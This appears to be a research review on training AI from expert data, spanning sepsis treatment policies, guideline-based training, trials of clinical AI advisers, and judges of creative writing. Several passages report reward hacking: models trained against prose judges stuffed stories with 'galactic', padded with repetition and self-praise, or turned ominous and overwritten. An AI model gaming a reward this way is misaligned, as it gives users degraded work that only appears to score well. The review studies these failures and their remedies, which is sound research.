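The best-known early attempt to learn treatment from patient records was the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. Every four hours, it recommended one of 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It learned from intensive-care records, with a reward when a patient survived and a penalty when one died. In a separate set of records, death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses it recommended.

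Critics doubted that this showed better treatment. Doctors may agree with such a system most often on straightforward patients, who would have done well anyway. In 2019 Gottesman and colleagues warned that programs of this kind may lack information that influenced the doctors, and that even a large database can contain very few patients who received the recommended treatment throughout. If doctors and the system agree half the time, with each decision independent of the others, only about 17 of 17,000 patients receive the recommended dose ten times in a row. Jeter and colleagues examined the recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether they made clinical sense.

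Later researchers have asked narrower questions. In 2025 Kalimouttou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to decide when to add the drug vasopressin for patients in septic shock. The learned rule started the drug earlier and in more patients than doctors did. Patients whose treatment resembled the rule died less often, after adjustment for recorded differences. This is an association in past records, so only a randomised trial could establish that following the rule saves lives. Weisenthal wrote in the same year that learning treatment policies purely from records might one day make randomisation unnecessary.

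### Training on guidelines

Guidelines avoid the confounding problem to the extent that they rest on randomised trials, and there are already thousands of pages of them. Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, turned guidelines into a source of automatically generated questions:

1. A language model extracted recommendations from 841 American guideline documents.
2. It converted each recommendation into a decision tree, and a program turned the tree into a Python function.
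3. The researchers ran the 2,793 resulting functions on invented patients to get the recommended action for each.
4. They changed one finding about a patient and ran the function again, keeping the cases where the recommendation changed.
5. They trained Qwen3.5 models to imitate worked answers to both kinds of question, then used GRPO to reward correct final answers to the first kind.

A function for bronchitis might recommend no antibiotic for an otherwise healthy adult. Changing one finding so that the patient shows signs of pneumonia would change the recommendation. Such cases give the model practice in identifying which facts matter.

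Shen and colleagues tested the nine-billion-parameter model on 300 cases from guidelines that they had kept out of training. The comparison model, called *direct QA* in the table, trained on the same questions, but with answers that a language model wrote by reading the guideline instead of running the function.

| Model | Correct action, all cases | Correct new action after a change that mattered |
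|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3.5 | 58.7% | 49% |
| Direct QA | 64.3% | 54% |
| MedGuideX | 68.3% | 61% |

More than half of the improvement came from practice with guideline questions in general. Running the functions added four points, or 12 of the 300 cases. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote both the cases and the reference answers, and each model was given the relevant guideline passage. The test therefore measured how well the models applied a guideline, judged against GPT-6.1 Sol's interpretation of it, and did not measure patient outcomes.

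The average score on four other medical tests, mostly of diagnosis, rose from 53.3% to 58.9%. Fine-tuning on the plain text of the guidelines lowered it by 4.8 points, so the form of the training data mattered a lot.

Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, point out that following a guideline and giving the right answer are different things. A valid series of steps may end with ordering a test when the question was which treatment to give. Two guidelines may also reach the same decision by different steps, so a reward for matching one of them penalises good reasoning that follows the other. Their method, *GUIDER*, generates several plausible series of steps for each patient and uses the reward

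R = R_answer + λ × R_answer × R_process

R_answer is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and R_process measures how closely the model's steps match the plausible ones. With λ = 0.5, a correct answer with a process score of 0.6 gets a reward of 1.3, and a wrong answer gets 0 however well its steps match. On a cancer benchmark built from guidelines, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 82.5 for accuracy and 73.5 for following the guideline, about three points more on each than the best competing method.

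Both methods pass on the guideline committee's errors along with its knowledge, much as an expert filter does. A 1975 guideline on ulcers, for example, would have compiled into a working Python function despite its medical errors. Shen and colleagues reduced outdated advice by keeping only the newest version of each duplicated guideline, but a model still keeps any rule that a committee withdraws after training. They also used only American sources, which built in American practice.

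### Training on rubrics

A rubric can reward behavior that no decision tree covers, such as telling a patient with bronchitis when to come back. Bhatt and Zitnik describe a rubric-based method, *FaithMed*, which scores the steps of a model's reasoning against criteria that clinicians designed. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether each criterion is met.

Suppose a rubric gives five points for advising against antibiotics and three for explaining which symptoms need urgent attention. Training will favour answers that do both, though reward hacking is still possible. It will not reward anything the rubric's writers left out. If Kaul and Khurshid's 86% is typical, most clinical criteria will come from guidelines, so a rubric may add less of the doctors' own experience than it seems to.

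Extra reward criteria can also make a model worse. When Shen and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that a language model judged consistent with the guideline, the trained model's average score on their four medical tests fell from 58.9% to 56.2%.

The people who write a rubric also pass on their values to the model. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) reports how 25 doctors answered 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option. Most of the 12 language models tested gave the same answer nearly every time, even where the doctors were divided. If developers rewarded the answers of one group of doctors, the model would repeat that group's priorities to every patient.

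Outcome data can show how many patients each option harms and helps, but settling these disagreements also requires someone to decide how to weigh a longer life against a patient's freedom. This weighing is part of the utility U in Weisenthal's formula, and it differs from patient to patient.

### Trials of AI advice

Few medical AI products have evidence that they improve patients' health. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA, 34 were linked to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

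Trials on written cases often show large benefits from using language models. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases, and half of the students had help from a language model. Those with help chose the correct diagnosis as most likely 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. The students had much less experience than practising doctors, and no patient's health depended on their answers.

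*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial of AMIE, Google's medical system, with general cardiologists. Those who used AMIE made fewer errors overall, and evaluators preferred their assessments. However, the cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. They usually caught these, and the paper concludes that it would be premature to use such models without supervision.

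The evidence on deaths is weaker. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of a hospital system that automatically calls an emergency team when its model detects a patient getting worse. Fewer inpatients died with the automatic alerts, but this is an association, and other changes in care could explain part of the difference.

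The strongest test of how a language model affects patients' outcomes took place in Kenya in 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Half of those in the trial had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which read their notes during each visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care, missed diagnoses and death.

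| Measure | With the assistant | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
| Better-rated diagnosis | – | – | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Better-rated treatment plan | – | – | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |

In the raw figures, treatment failure was slightly more common with the assistant, but it was less common after adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer. The two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics, which may explain the reversal. Neither difference was statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

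The last two rows come from doctors who reviewed 2,000 sets of notes. In their opinion, the assistant clearly improved care, but its effect on patients was too small for the trial to detect. Agweyu and colleagues had planned for treatment failures to halve, from 2% to 1%. They report that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. Two weeks may also have been too short for some benefits to appear, and GPT-4o is much weaker than current models.

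The advice also had less effect because clinical officers often didn't follow it fully. Reviewers rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but the officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases. The reviewers considered the officers' decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6%.

An earlier review at the same clinics, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, shows the opposite risk, that advice can agree with guidelines and still be unsafe. In 1,469 records from 2024, the assistant's advice agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time, but reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the records, and more than half of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. The assistant fully removed a risk in the officer's own notes in 8.0% of visits.

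None of these trials compared training methods, so they can't show whether a model trained on outcomes would give better advice than one trained on guidelines. The Kenyan trial did include one widely shared habit, prescribing antibiotics for fever. The assistant made no detectable difference to how often officers prescribed them correctly (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.48 to 1.55). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the habit may be too ingrained, or that the trial had too few such patients to detect a change.

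## Evidence from writing

A developer can run a C function or check on a patient after 14 days, but only readers can judge whether a story is good, and they often disagree. *Are some books better than others?* (Rosenbusch and Korthals, 2025) analysed 566,121 ratings of 49,674 books on Goodreads. Differences between books accounted for 3.5% of the variation in ratings, and differences between readers for 30.3%. Among experienced reviewers, the books' share rose to 7.7%.

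These figures partly exaggerate the disagreement. The readers' share measures how generous each person is with stars, not taste. Publishers had also rejected most of the bad manuscripts. And a weak shared preference becomes clearer when ratings are averaged. If books account for 3.5% of the variation in single ratings, the average ratings from two separate groups of 100 readers would still correlate at about 0.79.

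Repetition is another difficulty. A striking metaphor becomes a cliché once every story uses it, whereas an overflow check is as useful in the thousandth program as in the first. Someone who judges one story at a time can't see the repetition.

### Why probable phrases are often stock phrases

Suppose 100 writers describe a frightened character. Eight write "her heart pounded", and the other 92 each use a different phrase. A model that imitates them gives the stock phrase a probability of 8% and each of the others 1%. In a novel with 30 frightening moments, the model would use the stock phrase two or three times with normal sampling, about 12 times at a temperature of 0.5, and all 30 times with greedy sampling, which always picks the most likely phrase.

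Voting improved the chess models because weak players blunder in different ways. In prose, writers often make the same weak choices but different good ones, so voting removes the good ones.

Training on human ratings can have the same effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that annotators tend to favour answers that a base model finds more probable, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Researchers call this *typicality bias*. Suppose it adds α × log old(y|x) to the reward r, where old(y|x) is the model's probability for answer y before training. The formula for ideal training against a reward then becomes

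new(y|x) = old(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

If α equals β, the exponent is 2, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. The stock phrase would rise from 8% to 41% even with normal sampling and raters who thought all the phrases equally good. A more accurate reward model would not help, because the bias is in the ratings.

### How similar model stories are

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using prompts as short as "Write a story." At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories, a lighthouse in 51.2%, and a character called Elias in 26.5%.

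"Elias" was about 900 times as common in the models' stories as in a collection of recent novels, so the models did not get this from ordinary fiction. Hamilton and Mimno searched the training data of one of the four models, OLMo 3. Of the 78,958 stories used after its initial training, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the imitation data, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content makes these harmless stories a safe choice, but did not test this. A model can have a typical style that few human writers share.

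*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models also give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Its best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers seemed to fall into two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the rest contained many other comparisons, and time was one of the least varied of 12 topics.

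Schaeffer and colleagues also object that nobody had collected human answers to the same request. People might often choose a river too. Some of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, since between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the original study's similarity threshold. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity. Changing the prompt made the answers more varied.

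### Trained writers against models

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Three writers imitated each author, using 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the passage.

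The models worked under two conditions:

- **Prompting.** GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the copy to produce the excerpt from the description. They kept the passages that the writers had to emulate out of the training data.

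Readers then compared a human passage with a model's passage without knowing which was which. The 28 writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people served as general readers. They made 10,920 judgements about which passage was better written or closer to the author's style. The table shows how often the model's passage won, with the study's odds ratios in brackets.

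| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| General readers, writing quality | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |

The odds ratios make the differences look larger than they are. Each is the odds of choosing the model's passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one, which equals the square of the ordinary odds. A win rate of 74% means odds of about 2.8 to 1, and 2.8 squared is about 8. The percentages for prompted models follow from their odds ratios by the same relationship.

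Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference on both questions, apparently in part because it removed the usual signs of AI writing. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts were less likely to choose passages that the detector rated as more obviously AI-written, and clichés accounted for 16.4% of that effect, compared with almost none after fine-tuning.

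The fine-tuning used only imitation, with no reward for quality, but it changed whom the model imitated. An author's unusual habits are rare in a mixture of all writers' work but common in that author's own books, so a model trained on those books no longer defaults to the phrases that most writers share. The outside signal of quality came from the prize juries and critics who had singled out these authors, and from the researchers who selected them.

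The study doesn't show that a model can write better than the author it imitates. The human writers in the comparison were also imitating the authors, and the quality test did not include the authors' own passages. The models also worked from an outline, so they didn't have to invent anything to write about. The researchers did not fine-tune a copy of GPT-4o on ordinary published prose, so some of the improvement could have come from undoing the habits of its chat training, regardless of how good the author was. The prompted models are now old, and newer ones might do better with experts.

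### A judge trained on editors' changes

Besides imitating admired authors, developers can bring in expert taste by training a model to score prose. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) did this in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, using 1,282 paragraphs that language models had written and trained writers had then edited. They treated each edited version as better than the original, and also used quality scores from 1 to 10 for both versions. The model therefore learned the taste of trained writers, particularly what they remove from AI prose.

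The trained judge averaged 74.3% accuracy on a benchmark made from five sets of comparisons. GPT-4o scored 40.9%, worse than guessing, largely because it chose AI prose over human prose. But the trained judge's average was raised by its 99.8% score on a set that compared AI text with human text, and an AI detector that did not assess quality scored 100% on the same set. When both passages were by skilled human writers, the trained judge was right 67.3% of the time.

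The researchers also tested the judge on new writing. For each of 100 drafts, a model produced 20 revisions and the judge picked the best one. Nine professional writers ranked the draft, a random revision and the judge's choice. The judge's choice had the best average rank (1.58), followed by the random revision (2.09) and the draft (2.26). The writers agreed with the judge's preferences 66% of the time overall and 80% of the time when its scores differed by more than three points.

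Experts preferred the finished text that the judge selected, but the judge was not used to train the model that wrote it. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu say the results were still far below expert quality.

### A judge trained on Reddit votes

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built *LitBench* from Reddit users' votes on stories written for the same prompt. To make the votes more meaningful, they kept only pairs in which the more popular story appeared later and so had less time to collect votes. They also balanced the pairs by length, because voters tended to favour longer stories. The training set had 43,827 pairs.

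The best judge agreed with Reddit voters on 78% of new pairs, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It did less well on stories written by models. Fein and colleagues generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and showed crowd workers the judge's highest- and lowest-ranked stories for each prompt. The workers chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41% of the time, a small difference for the two extremes of 64 stories. The researchers did not test the judge with experts. They note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and that the judge reflects their preferences.

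### Reinforcement learning with rubrics

Rubrics replace votes with written criteria. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that a four-billion-parameter model trained this way beat its original version in 73.9% of comparisons on a fiction test. Language models judged the comparisons, so the result does not show what experts would prefer. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews evidence that such judges give higher scores to text they can easily predict, which could bring typicality bias back into training.

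*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes rubrics aligned with expert writing, with authors' real continuations of their stories as the reference. Training raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score from 2.8 to 8.2, above every frontier model tested. In a blind comparison, the trained model's continuations beat the original model's by 19 to 1. The original model was poor at following a story's style, so this comparison was easy to win. A blind comparison with the frontier models would be a better test.

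*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes Zou and Xu's argument that rubrics are poorly suited to creative work, because a good story can have merits its evaluators never anticipated. They propose training models on experts' written reasoning instead.

### Mannered and padded prose

Judges of prose are easy to exploit, and the reward hacking is often visible in the text. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model to maximise the LitBench judge's score. The score kept rising, but results on a separate writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

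As a remedy, the researchers had another model read samples during training and describe patterns that the judge seemed to over-reward. Each story then lost half a point for every listed pattern it contained. The benchmark result at the end of training rose to 60.5. In a parallel experiment on counselling, they retrained the judge on the patterns they had found, but the model being trained soon found new ones to exploit.

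Other judges produced other mannerisms:

- *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that one reward led a model to add explanations and praise of its own work. These additions were more than three times as long as those of a model that had only had fine-tuning.
- *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) describes a model that repeated passages in slightly different words to reach the required length, and a judge that favoured sophisticated-sounding terms.
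- *RLMR* (2025) found that training on a writing reward alone made answers much longer and worse at following instructions.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model whenever a language-model judge preferred its story to a human one. More than half of the model's stories became ominous, compared with 10% of the human stories, and 30% of the model's stories were overwritten. The researchers then added a second network, the *discriminator*, which learned to tell summaries of human stories from summaries of the model's stories. They changed the reward to the judge's verdict multiplied by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the story was human.

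This penalises repetition directly. If 10% of human stories and 50% of the model's stories are ominous, an ideal discriminator using only tone gives an ominous story a 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 17% chance of being human, and any other story a 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 64% chance. An ominous story that wins gets about a quarter of the reward of another winning story, and the penalty shrinks as ominous stories become rarer. The method made the stories more varied while keeping most of the gain in win rate, which rose from 2% to 22%. Its target was the range of styles in popular Reddit stories, so it restored human variety but did not aim for anything better.

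### Expert and crowd taste

In the study of 50 authors, experts agreed with one another much more than general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on the quality of the prompted passages was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined the reasons readers gave. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional impact. Experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, and how imagery and syntax served the meaning.

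Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar division in five earlier datasets with 101 readers. They fitted a separate model to each reader's choices, using 17 features of the texts. One group of readers, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how themes and emotions developed. But experts and non-experts had generally read different collections of stories, so some of the difference may come from the stories.

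A judge trained on one group's taste may be of little use for predicting the other's. The judge trained on editors' changes correctly predicted only 51% of the benchmark's crowd votes, about the same as guessing.

Training on crowd votes would pull a model back toward typical taste, which differs from typical practice. Most people can enjoy a story they could not have written, so a model trained on their votes could still write better than most of them, by their own standard. But it would probably keep many of the habits that experts dislike. General readers already chose the prompted models' prose 57% of the time, so training on their votes would do little to remove its clichés. Pooling the votes also cancels out individual tastes and leaves what most readers share.

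Votes also depend on who is voting. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of Reddit stories and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, which reflects the taste of a particular community.

### Writing for a particular reader

Some researchers reject a single standard for prose. Marco and colleagues argue that what counts as good writing depends on the reader, and Rosenbusch and Korthals call even an extreme version of this view justifiable. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most creative writing is meant for non-experts and judged by them. On this view, a model exceeds typical practice when its writing serves a particular reader or purpose better than the usual text would.

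Suppose 40% of readers like plain prose best, 35% lyrical prose and 25% comic prose. A model trained to win the most votes could end up writing plain prose for everyone, though it is the favourite of only 40%. A model that learned each reader's taste could give nearly all of them their favourite style. The statin decision is similar, since the best choice depends on how much a patient minds the side effects.

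The evidence on experts' judgment of writing is mixed. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* cites a 2004 study that found very high agreement among experts on teenagers' stories, poems and essays. It also cites a 1975 experiment in which a publisher rejected a retyped copy of a novel that had won the National Book Award. Readers may largely agree about which writing is bad but disagree about which good writing is best. That would explain why experts agreed fairly well when one passage was full of AI clichés, while Goodreads users agreed little about published books.

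Experiments could test how far taste is personal. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) describes judges fitted to individual expert annotators. Even a judge with half a billion parameters predicted the annotators' verdicts better than GPT-5 on every measure except precision, though GPT-5 saw only one example from each annotator. The next step would be to train a writing model for each reader and have readers compare unlabelled outputs from their own model and a stranger's. If readers consistently preferred their own model's writing, no single judge could serve them all, but if they liked both equally, a shared standard would be enough.

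Researchers could directly measure whether practical writing achieves its purpose. For example, they could send some colleagues a memo with the request in the first line and others the same memo with the request in the last paragraph, then count how many in each group do what it asks. These counts would be outcome labels that don't depend on anyone's taste.

Readers in the blind comparisons judged one pair of passages at a time, so the comparisons did not measure how readers respond to clichés that recur across many stories. A reader who enjoys one story about Elias and his lighthouse may enjoy the twentieth less. Researchers could test this by giving each reader a month of stories from a single model and recording whether they keep reading.
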